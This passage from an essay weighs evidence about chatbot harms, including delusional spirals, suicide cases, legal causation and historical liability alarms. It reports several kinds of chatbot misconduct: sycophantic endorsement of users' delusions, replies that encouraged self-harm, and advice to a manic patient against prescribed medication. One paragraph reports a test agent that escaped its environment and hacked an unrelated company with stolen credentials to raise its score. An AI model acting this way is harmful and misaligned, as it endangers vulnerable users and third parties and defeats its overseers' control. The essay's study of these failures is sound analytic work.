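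*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* has stronger evidence for what happened, because the researchers could read the conversations. They obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people, whom they found through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. The survey's advertising included a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the presence of delusions in all 19 logs is a result of how they were selected, not a finding.

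More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition, which includes summarising what the user has just written. The chatbots did this in 36% of their messages, but chatbots also do it for people asking about spreadsheets. The study has no logs from heavy users who stayed well, so we can't tell whether 70% is unusual.

The logs are much better evidence that particular failures exist than of how common they are. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, each of which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. These percentages could be quite different for other users, but the chatbot did give these replies, however the participants were chosen. The paper gives conflicting figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot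 encouraged violent thoughts, so the share is uncertain even within the sample. However, the paper quotes one reply that plainly encouraged them.

Comparisons within the logs are also fairly reliable. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. This supports part of the lawyers' case about engagement, at least for these 19 people. It doesn't show that romance kept them talking, because people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. Showing that a company designed the behaviour to hold their attention would take internal documents.

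The two studies aren't fully independent of each other or of the press coverage. Their participants were recruited through the same group over the same months, and some of the people in the chat-log study had already appeared in prominent news stories. When a newspaper and both studies describe the same pattern, the evidence may come from some of the same people.

### Failures that courts, defence lawyers and developers find

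Other failures reach the public without a product-liability suit or a support group, and each of these routes favours its own kind of case.

Courts catch invented legal citations themselves. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The other side's lawyers couldn't find the cases. Such errors are unusually easy to catch, because a citation is either real or not and an opponent has a strong reason to check it. The judge's order then becomes a public record of the error. In Li and colleagues' sample, all but one of the incidents that combined hallucination with harm to civil rights involved false information in court. For such cases, they recorded both the model's false output and the lawyer's failure to check it.

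These cases are good evidence that models invent sources and that professionals rely on those sources, but not that lawyers are unusually careless. A doctor or an accountant who relies on an invented source has no opponent checking it, so the same mistake can go unnoticed for years.

Wrongful arrests after face recognition usually become known through a defence lawyer. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software matched his driver's licence photo to video of a shoplifter. He learned about the software while detectives were questioning him, and civil liberties lawyers later made the case public. Many suspects would never find out, because the police can present the match as an ordinary lead. A lawyer who doesn't know about the software can't challenge it, and if the defendant pleads guilty, there may never be a reason to investigate how the police identified them.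 The known cases therefore over-represent people who had a solid alibi and a lawyer who asked about the identification. These cases prove that false matches have led to arrests, but they can't be used to calculate a false-match rate because they don't include the total number of searches.

Some failures are visible only to the developer. Hilbert describes a test in which a developer switched off an AI agent's safety classifiers to measure its raw hacking ability. The agent escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company's systems, apparently to raise its test score. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days. The company could have noticed an intruder, but would have had little chance of working out that the intruder was a model taking a test.

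Such a failure becomes public if the developer notices it, understands it and decides to disclose it, or if somebody leaks it. No bereaved family will hire a lawyer over it, and no user has a transcript to post. A careful company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will appear to have more of these failures than a company that never looks.

### Existence is easier to show than share

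These records are most reliable as evidence that a type of failure exists. A single case can show this, however unusual the person or lawyer involved, if there is something to inspect, such as a complete log or a court order about a fake citation. A complaint that has not been tested in court is weaker evidence, because it may quote a chat accurately but be wrong about why the company built the product that way.

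Claims about what share of failures are of a given type are much less reliable, such as claims that misuse causes most AI harm, that technical faults are a minor problem, or that design defects are becoming more common. Supporting any of these requires knowing how likely each type of failure is to be noticed and recorded. Comparing the samples can't settle the matter, whether they agree or disagree, because their sources and definitions differ too much. Adding more incident reports wouldn't help if they came through the same channels.

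A developer can still use the list, because every failure on it is worth testing for, including those with only one well-documented case. But a developer who set priorities by the number of entries would focus heavily on the failures that lawyers and reporters can see, and might never test whether the safeguards weaken late in a long conversation.

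## Whether AI caused the harm in the reported cases

A chatbot can fail badly without causing the harm that follows. If it encourages a suicidal man and he dies the next day, the transcript proves that it failed, but he might have died that day anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conversation. Researchers usually estimate this by comparing people who had some exposure with similar people who had none.

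Public cases don't allow a comparison between people who use chatbots and people who don't, because everyone in them used AI and came to harm. Suppose 40 of every 10,000 heavy chatbot users have a psychotic breakdown in a given year. If 40 of every 10,000 similar people who avoid chatbots also have one, chatbots probably aren't adding any. If only 10 do, chatbots may be causing three-quarters of the users' breakdowns. The 40 users' stories and transcripts could be the same in both situations. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) conclude in *Characterizing the spiral* that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They add that nobody knows how many people use chatbots intensively and stay well.

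### How many chatbot users would die by suicide anyway

About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT has roughly 900 million weekly users, and on the estimate that Mengesha and colleagues use, 18% of them are in the United States. That makes 162 million people, or about 48% of the country. If they die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number of deaths among them is

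*49,000 × 0.48 ≈ 23,500 a year*

even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. The figure is rough. Some people have several accounts, and older men, who have a high suicide rate, probably use chatbots less than young people do. But if only a quarter of Americans used a chatbot every week, the answer would still be about 12,000.

The coordinated California proceeding included 33 suits by December 2026. Not all concern suicides, and at least one death happened abroad. Even if all 33 concerned American suicides from a single year, there would be about one suit for every 700 deaths we would expect by chance.

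Comparing the 23,500 deaths with the 33 lawsuits doesn't show that the lawsuits are only coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. The 23,500 is an estimate of how many users die each year, and the 33 is a count of families who found a transcript and hired a lawyer. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 235 extra deaths a year, several times the number of suits. National statistics wouldn't reveal a change of that size in either direction, since the yearly total often changes by more than that.

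The lawsuits rest on more than the fact that someone used a chatbot, because most of the families have transcripts of conversations about suicide. But if one in 20 of the 23,500 had told ChatGPT about their intentions, there would be almost 1,200 such transcripts a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. The existence of a transcript is therefore weak evidence of cause, and a court has to look at what is in it.

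### "But for" and "substantial factor"

In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Courts usually apply the but-for test, which the AI Incident Database's editors also use. Under this test, a chatbot's replies caused a suicide if the person would probably have lived had the chatbot replied differently. This can be true even if depression, a job loss and a break-up were also necessary for the death, because one death can have several but-for causes.

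The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house, each person who started one can truthfully say that the other fire would have destroyed it. Courts developed the "substantial factor" test partly for such cases. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are, judges usually tell jurors that a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct ordinarily doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the two tests mostly give the same answer. They could differ for a man who got equally strong encouragement from a chatbot and from an online forum.

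A plaintiff can lose even after proving that a suicide wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. Many courts have treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which can end the defendant's legal responsibility.

### When a doubled risk is enough

Sometimes there is no direct evidence of what caused one person's illness, and experts turn to studies of whole populations. These give a relative risk (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people. Lawyers then convert it into a probability that the exposure caused a given case:

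*probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR*

The formula counts only the extra cases as caused by the exposure. In the table, 100 people in a group of users would have died even without the product.

| Relative risk | Deaths with the product | Extra deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, so the relative risk has to be above 2. Some courts have used this doubling of risk as a threshold in cases about drugs and chemicals.

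The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object that the formula can understate causation because it counts only the extra cases. Take the first row, where the relative risk is 1.5. Of the 150 people who died during the year, 100 would have died that year anyway. Suppose 60 of those 100 would have lived several months longer without the product. The product then contributed to 110 of the 150 deaths, or 73%, but the formula still gives 33%. A study that only counts deaths at the end of the year can't show that those 60 people died sooner because of the product.

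The formula also fails if a product saves some people and kills others. Suppose it prevents 30 of the original 100 deaths and causes 80 new ones. The total is again 150 and the relative risk is still 1.5, but the product caused 53% of the deaths, enough to pass the legal threshold. Chatbots might well have both effects. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 3% of student users of an AI companion reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

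Greenland and Robins's argument that the formula gives a minimum probability holds only if the relative risk is correct. If heavy users were already more ill than the comparison group, the relative risk will be too high, and so will the probability. The relative risk is also an average, and one plaintiff may be much more or less vulnerable than the average user.

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide, so there is not yet a relative risk for chatbots to put into the formula. Jurors will have to decide mostly from evidence about the individual, and the main evidence is the chat log.

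### What a chat log can show

A log records what each side wrote and in what order. Sometimes it also helps to explain what the user did next.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a British man in his thirties who gave his doctors a complete transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT. He had no psychiatric history. He arrived at an emergency department after a week of euphoria and grandiose ideas, having slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT had told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It occasionally urged caution, for example about leaving his job, but mostly it affirmed his beliefs and played down the possibility that he was manic. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice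 had influenced his decision.

This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT affected his refusal. The log contains the advice, his refusal was consistent with it, and he connected the two. The evidence that ChatGPT caused his psychosis is much weaker. His symptoms began after an event where he took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and can't determine how much the chatbot contributed, if at all.

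A newspaper could have accurately described a man with no history of mental illness who talked to ChatGPT day and night and ended up in a psychiatric hospital, without mentioning the drugs, which are another possible cause. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, similarly warns in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that media reports may lack medical context such as a family history of schizophrenia.

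Even a full transcript has gaps. Shah and Morrin couldn't rule out that the man had asked ChatGPT to be supportive in a chat they hadn't seen. A transcript doesn't record sleep, drugs or arguments at home unless the user mentions them. It also can't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had told him to take the olanzapine.

With enough messages, researchers can at least test whether the chatbot's words predict the user's. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using the logs of the 19 delusional users studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Software marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. They fitted the model twice, once with influence in both directions and once with none from the chatbot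 to the user. The two-way version fitted the data far better, which counts against the idea that the chatbots were only echoing their users.

The users had a strong but short-lived effect on the chatbots, while the chatbots' effect on the users was weaker and lasted longer. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the most persistent influence. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot's next message would be delusional, so once a chatbot had endorsed an idea, it tended to keep endorsing it.

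Mehta and colleagues say this kind of prediction is necessary but not sufficient to establish causation. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm without causing it, and a worsening mania could similarly drive both sides of a conversation. When the software marked a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The data again included no logs from heavy users who stayed well.

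### When the illness comes first

Heavy chatbot use could be a result of psychosis instead of its cause. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of mania, and in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he suggests that long chatbot sessions may sometimes be one too. Someone who can't sleep and has urgent ideas at four in the morning may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake.

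Causation can run in both directions in the same person. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the illness worse. Sarma raises the possibility that a chatbot brings forward an episode that would have happened later. On Greenland and Robins's argument, the legal formula can miss this kind of harm.

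Dates alone may not show whether heavy chatbot use came before a psychosis, because psychosis often develops for months before anyone notices. If a man's use tripled in March and his family noticed his delusions in May, the illness may still have started in January. Old messages to friends, school records or a doctor's notes could reveal earlier symptoms that a chat log starting in March would miss.

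An apparent relapse can be just as hard to interpret. Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she was short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant. According to Augustin and colleagues, she relapsed when she went back to the chatbot after stopping her antipsychotics. This resembles a rechallenge in drug safety, in which a patient takes a suspected drug again to see whether the reaction returns, but stopping the antipsychotics could explain the relapse by itself.

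Relatives usually work out the order of events after they know the outcome. This invites hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. A mother who reads her son's chats after his death may see warning signs in dark jokes and late-night messages that she might have dismissed as teenage dramatics if he had lived.

Patients' own accounts have a similar weakness. After he recovered, the man in Shah and Morrin's report wrote that technology had amplified his vulnerability. By then the hospital had barred him from ChatGPT and taught him about the limits of health information from AI. He may well be right, but his view isn't independent of what his doctors thought.

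Reviewers could limit hindsight bias by reading logs from users who died and from similar users who didn't, all cut off at the same stage, without knowing which were which. If they couldn't tell the two groups apart, the warning signs that seem obvious in a complaint would be much weaker evidence.

### Experiments on chatbots and on people

Experiments can avoid these problems because the researcher decides who or what gets which treatment. Most experiments so far have tested chatbots, so they show what a model will write, which is only part of the case for general causation.

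Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the 19 users whom Mehta and colleagues studied. They gave newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had them write the next reply. Another model then scored the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour:

| | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
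| Encouraged or enabled harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% of the original replies. But when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Companies have since replaced the newest models in the study, so these figures only cover progress up to early 2026.

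Most of the original replies whose source is known came from GPT-4o, yet when Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations (middle column), its replies were much better. The researchers expected this because they had picked the conversations for their harmful replies. A model's output varies, so a new attempt is usually less bad than an answer selected for being among the worst. The test also left out features of the public app, such as memory of past chats, which could explain part of the difference. Lawyers select transcripts in much the same way as the researchers did. The replies in a complaint are real, but the same model might have answered differently on another day.

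Other differences between tests and apps can make models look more dangerous than they were. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compares five chatbots in their public apps with the same models accessed through the API, which software developers use. On one very risky question, Claude answered directly in all 100 attempts through the API and in none through the app. Grok answered directly in 100 attempts through the API and 16 through the app. A plaintiff's expert who tested only the API could seriously misjudge what a teenager saw in the app.

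Some researchers use software to simulate the user as well. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares a chatbot's replies to simulated users with the same level of distress, with and without a delusional belief, to isolate the effect of the belief on the replies. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds its simulated users from Reddit posts and treats the conversations as stress tests. Neither design can show how the replies affect a real person.

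Two randomised experiments measured effects on people, though not on illness. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants told a chatbot their guess and received further examples. Of those given random examples that fitted the true rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with 5.9% of those using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.1 group's confidence rose about as much as that of a group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses.

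Batista and Griffiths explain why even a perfectly rational person could be misled this way. An agreeable chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the truth, as an honest source would. Someone who guessed "increases by two" sees 8, 10, 12 and counts it as independent support, although the chatbot chose it because of the guess. The user grows more confident with each round without learning anything new about whether the guess is right. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a similar idea in a formal model, which shows that such a spiral is possible but not that it happened to any of the plaintiffs.

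Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants made choices about matters such as investing and sharing money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow. Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened the effect, but people who used it still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot.

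The two findings are compatible, since agreeable advice from a chatbot can be worse than unbiased evidence but better than no advice. Batista and Griffiths made the first comparison, and Conlon and Schwardmann made the second. Their experiments make it credible that sycophancy can strengthen a false belief, but also show that it often doesn't. Neither experiment resembles weeks of conversation with someone who is losing touch with reality, and no one has tested whether sycophancy can turn an odd idea into psychosis or a suicidal thought into a death.

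It is also unclear whether chatbots' safe replies help. Zuromski and colleagues mention interviews with adults whom chatbots had referred to a crisis line during a crisis. None reported calling it, and some found the referral distressing. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's chats is therefore weak evidence that the referrals protected him.

### Why clinicians disagree

Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, thinks that chatbots can make people more ill. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* he rates conviction in a belief on a scale from 1% to 100%. Many people hold unusual ideas that they partly doubt, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing can raise their conviction. When it reaches 100%, he defines the idea as a delusion. For years he has seen online articles and videos do the same to his patients, but he considers a chatbot more persuasive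 because it replies like a person. He adds that it is probably more common, though less publicised, for someone who already has a psychotic illness to talk to a chatbot and stop taking their medication.

Torous, who also treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that people aren't coming to the hospital and blaming AI, and that chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it.

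His experience is good evidence against a large epidemic, since emergency departments would notice one, but weaker evidence against a small effect. Patients seldom arrive with a theory of what caused their delusions, and the hospital studies suggest that staff often don't record chatbot use. Girgis's view could overstate the effect, because he can see a patient's conviction rise during months of chatting but not how far it would have risen without the chatbot.

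Torous and Girgis disagree less than readers would think from the headlines. Torous accepts that chatbots can amplify existing delusions, and Girgis thinks that most people at risk already have some predisposition or a firmly held idea. The Vanderbilt cases fit both views, since the chatbot was an amplifier in far more of them than it was a catalyst.

The law doesn't excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually fragile, so a user's earlier illness is not in itself a defence for the company. If a chatbot persuades a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia to stop her medication, it may be a but-for cause of her relapse, hospital stay and lost job, even though it didn't cause her schizophrenia. Many disputes will therefore depend on how the user would have been over the same period without the chatbot, which is harder to establish than whether they were ill before using it.

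### The study that could settle it

The ideal experiment would assign people at random to a chatbot that endorses delusions or one that doesn't. Mehta and colleagues rule this experiment out as unethical. The alternative is to compare users with non-users, or users who received different replies, after making the groups as similar as possible.

Zuromski and colleagues propose a cohort study, which follows people over time. Teenagers at high risk, recruited for example from a psychiatric ward, would share their chat logs and answer short surveys several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. Researchers could then see whether suicidal thoughts tend to increase after a conversation or were already increasing before it. In related work, Sarma's group has begun inviting psychiatric patients to send in their chat logs, which it will compare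 with what it knows about their mental health.

Cohort studies work less well for deaths because deaths are too rare. In a study of 100,000 ordinary users, about 14 would die by suicide each year at the national rate. If chatbots raised the risk by half, there would be about 21 suicides, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

A case-control study would be more practical. Researchers would start with every suicide in several states over a year, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot. They would match each person who died with several living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history, and compare everyone's chatbot use over the same months. If 30% of those who died and 15% of the others had been having long personal conversations with a chatbot, the odds ratio would be (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (15 ÷ 85), or about 2.4. Because suicide is rare, this is close to the relative risk,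 and the formula would give a probability of causation of about 59%.

Emerging illness could still explain part of such a result. To test this, researchers could take people who told a chatbot they were suicidal and compare those who got dangerous replies with those who got safe ones. The reply depends partly on which model the company was running that month, which has nothing to do with how ill the user was. If these users died more often while a more dangerous model was running, illness would be a much less convincing explanation.

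Both comparisons need the companies' records of chatbot use, both for people who died and for living users. Without those records, researchers would have to rely on bereaved relatives' accounts for the first group and self-reports for the second. Relatives who had searched the person's phone for an explanation would probably report more chatbot use than living users would, even if chatbots had made no difference to the deaths.

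## How earlier alarms led by lawsuits turned out

Nobody has yet compared the chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar people who didn't. Researchers have made such comparisons for several older products that became notorious through lawsuits, news stories or doctors' reports, so we can check whether later studies supported what the public cases suggested.

### Bendectin and birth defects

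Bendectin was a pill for nausea in pregnancy. At its peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant American women took it. From the late 1960s, letters in medical journals linked it to birth defects. The press reported the claims, and law firms ran publicity campaigns against the drug. By 1983, when the manufacturer withdrew the drug, more than 300 suits were pending. The company gave financial reasons, since insurance cost it $10 million a year and the drug brought in only $13 million. Four officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tell this history in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014).

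About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect. There were roughly 3.6 million births a year, a quarter of them to women who used Bendectin, so about 27,000 exposed babies a year would have had a defect even if the drug was harmless. Lawyers could easily have found 300 plaintiffs among them.

In *Bendectin and birth defects* (1994), McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues pooled 27 studies that compared pregnancies with and without exposure to the drug. The relative risk of any defect was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04, so an overall increase of more than about 4% is unlikely. Among the six types of defect they checked separately, the highest relative risk was 1.11, for missing or shortened limbs, and chance could explain it.

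The withdrawal provided another test. If Bendectin had doubled the risk of birth defects for a quarter of babies, the overall rate should have fallen by a fifth afterward. According to Slaughter and her co-authors, the rate in 1985 to 1987 was the same as in 1978 to 1980. A rise in one rare defect could be too small to show in that total, but *Bendectin and birth defects. II* (Kutcher, Engle and colleagues, 2003) looked at specific defects and found no change that matched the end of Bendectin use.

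Hospital stays for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in the late 1970s to 15 or 16 per 1,000 between 1981 and 1987. Other changes in medical care could explain part of the rise, but the loss of the only approved treatment probably contributed. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again 30 years after the drug was withdrawn.

### Silicone implants and the MMR vaccine

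In the 1980s and 1990s, thousands of American women sued over silicone breast implants, which they blamed for lupus, rheumatoid arthritis and other connective-tissue diseases. Dow Corning, the best-known manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Here too, many plaintiffs could have become ill by coincidence. If a million women had implants and 1% of women have such a disease, about 10,000 would have had both by chance.

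A pooled analysis of 20 studies, which the federal courts paid for, found that the relative risk of a definite connective-tissue disease with breast implants was 0.80 (0.62 to 1.04). The National Academies' *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) also concluded that the existing reviews didn't support a link. There was less evidence on individual diseases. For Sjögren's syndrome, which dries out the eyes and mouth, the interval was 0.65 to 3.11, so the studies couldn't rule out a tripling of the risk.

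Lieberman and Zuckerman (2000), however, point out in *Do Breast Implants Cause Disease?* that five of the 20 studies had not appeared in peer-reviewed journals. *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say* adds that the research looked for a few classic autoimmune diseases but not for the pain, memory loss and fatigue that women with implants most often reported. Research on chatbots could repeat this mistake if it measured only diagnosed psychosis, because finding no increase would not rule out harm to people's sleep, work or marriages.

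Lawyers were involved in the alarm over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine before the first study appeared. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. Parents or doctors linked the onset to the vaccine in eight of the children. But children receive MMR at about the age when the first signs of autism appear, so some will show signs soon after the vaccine by coincidence, and the paper had no comparison group to check for this. In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had arranged funding for the research, and that some of the children's families were involved in the litigation. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

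The Danish epidemiologist Anders Hviid and his colleagues later followed 657,461 children, about 1% of whom were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children had 0.93 times the risk of autism of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Anyone who treated the 12 children and the lawsuits as separate warnings would have counted much the same evidence twice.

### Toyota's runaway cars

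Toyota owners complained that their cars had sped up on their own, and many suspected the electronic throttle. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined their complaints in *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011). Between January 2000 and early March 2010, NHTSA had received about 3,000 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Of these, 71% arrived after October 2009, when Toyota announced a recall over floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal. A quarter of the unintended-acceleration complaints filed in early 2010 described incidents more than a year old.

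By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents, covering 93 deaths. Only 21 seemed to specifically claim unintended acceleration, and 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle. NHTSA traced just one of the incidents to the vehicle, a crash near San Diego in which a floor mat trapped the pedal and four people died. It also confirmed a second fatal crash of this kind that nobody had filed a complaint about.

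Investigators had physical evidence from the cars as well as complaints. Brake pads from cars with trapped pedals showed heat damage from miles of braking at full throttle. In other crashes, data recorders showed that drivers had pressed the accelerator and not the brake. They confirmed two mechanical faults, trapped pedals and sticking pedals. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles over these faults and paid $48.8 million in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011).

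NASA engineers found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that Toyota drivers described. Two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle, but there was no sign that this had happened on the road. NASA's principal engineer called an electronic cause unlikely but not impossible, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the inquiry, objects that NASA found tin whiskers, tiny metal hairs that can short a circuit, in virtually every pedal of one type and should have investigated further. An Oklahoma jury sided with the plaintiffs in 2013 after a software expert testified about flaws in the throttle code. The electronic theory is therefore unconfirmed, a weaker conclusion than the one on Bendectin.

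When a driver presses the wrong pedal, the car's design may be partly responsible. In the 1980s the Audi 5000 drew 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 across all makes, partly because of television coverage. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* recounts that investigators blamed drivers' pedal mistakes but suspected that an unfamiliar pedal layout and a surging engine had made those mistakes more likely. Similarly, an AI company that blames a death on misuse could be right about what the user did and still have built a product that makes misuse easy.

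### DES and a rare cancer

Doctors, not lawyers, raised the alarm about diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Until 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, which describes the original study. By 1969 the hospital's doctors had seen several cases in young women.

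Arthur Herbst and two colleagues studied seven of these patients and one from elsewhere. They matched each patient with four women born at the same hospital within five days of her, then asked all the mothers about drugs, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, but none of the other 32 mothers had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven daughters exposed to DES being patients would have been about one in 2.3 million. The FDA acted against the use of DES in pregnancy the same year, 1971.

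Doctors gave DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before, so the troubled pregnancies, rather than the drug, might have caused the cancer. Herbst's team did find a link between those problems and the cancer, but it was weaker than the link with DES. Later research strengthened the case against the drug. In *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011), Hoover, Hyer and colleagues found four cases of the cancer among 4,652 exposed women, about 39 times the 0.102 cases predicted by national rates.

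The drug did cause the cancer cases, but they were a poor guide to its typical harm. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) reports that people at first feared exposed daughters would have a high chance of developing the cancer, but the risk turned out to be about one in 1,000. Infertility was far more common. Hoover and colleagues found it in 33.3% of exposed women and 15.5% of unexposed women, or about 178 extra cases per 1,000 exposed women. Because infertility was common anyway, an infertile woman had little reason to suspect a pill her mother once took, and researchers had to compare thousands of women to measure the increase.

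### Asbestos and the silica "epidemic"

Medical evidence also came before the mass lawsuits over asbestos. In 1964 the physician Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported that 45 of 632 American insulation workers had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with an expected 6.6. Asbestos disease still kills thousands of people a year, according to AuntMinnie's *The heavy toll of asbestos disease*.

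This didn't make every claim valid. By January 2009, one federal proceeding contained 3.3 million pending asbestos claims (Robreno, *In re Asbestos Products Liability Litigation*, 2009). Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had six independent specialists reread 492 chest X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. The doctors hired by plaintiffs' lawyers had found lung abnormalities in 95.9% of the X-rays, while the specialists found them in 4.5% of their readings, according to AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*.

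Lawyers who mostly represented defendants had paid for that study, and its lead author had consulted for the defence, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004). Still, doctors normally disagree about such X-rays only around a third of the time, so the funding is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Company experts are biased too. In coal miners' claims for black lung, doctors hired by employers read 84.4% of X-rays as negative, compared with 51.3% for doctors hired by miners, according to Health Imaging's *‘Alarming’ bias among doctors analyzing chest X-rays for black lung disease*.

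Some of the firms that had screened workers for asbestos disease then turned to silicosis, a sometimes fatal scarring of the lungs caused by silica dust. New silicosis claims in Mississippi rose from about 76 in 2001 to about 10,642 in 2002. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas calculated that eight new silicosis cases a year would be normal for the state (*In re Silica Products Liability Litigation*, 2005).

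The judge, Janis Graham Jack, found that 12 doctors had diagnosed all of the roughly 9,000 plaintiffs who had submitted details. About 8,000 other doctors had treated the same people, apparently without noticing the disease. Screening companies took X-rays in shop and restaurant car parks, and drew their first lists of people to test from law firms' existing asbestos clients. Jack called the result a "phantom epidemic" and wrote that the diagnoses "were manufactured for money". She accepted that some claims were probably genuine. She formally excluded expert testimony in only one case, because she lacked jurisdiction over most of the others.

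### What separated true alarms from false ones

One difference is how many cases chance alone would have produced:

| Alarm | Cases expected by chance | Cases that came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bendectin and birth defects | About 27,000 a year among exposed babies | More than 300 lawsuits |
| Implants and connective-tissue disease | About 10,000 women | Thousands of lawsuits |
| DES and vaginal or cervical cancer | 0.1 among 4,652 women | 4 |
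| Asbestos and cancer of the lung or its lining | 6.6 among 632 workers | 45 deaths |
| Silica and silicosis in Mississippi | About 8 a year | About 10,642 claims in 2002 |
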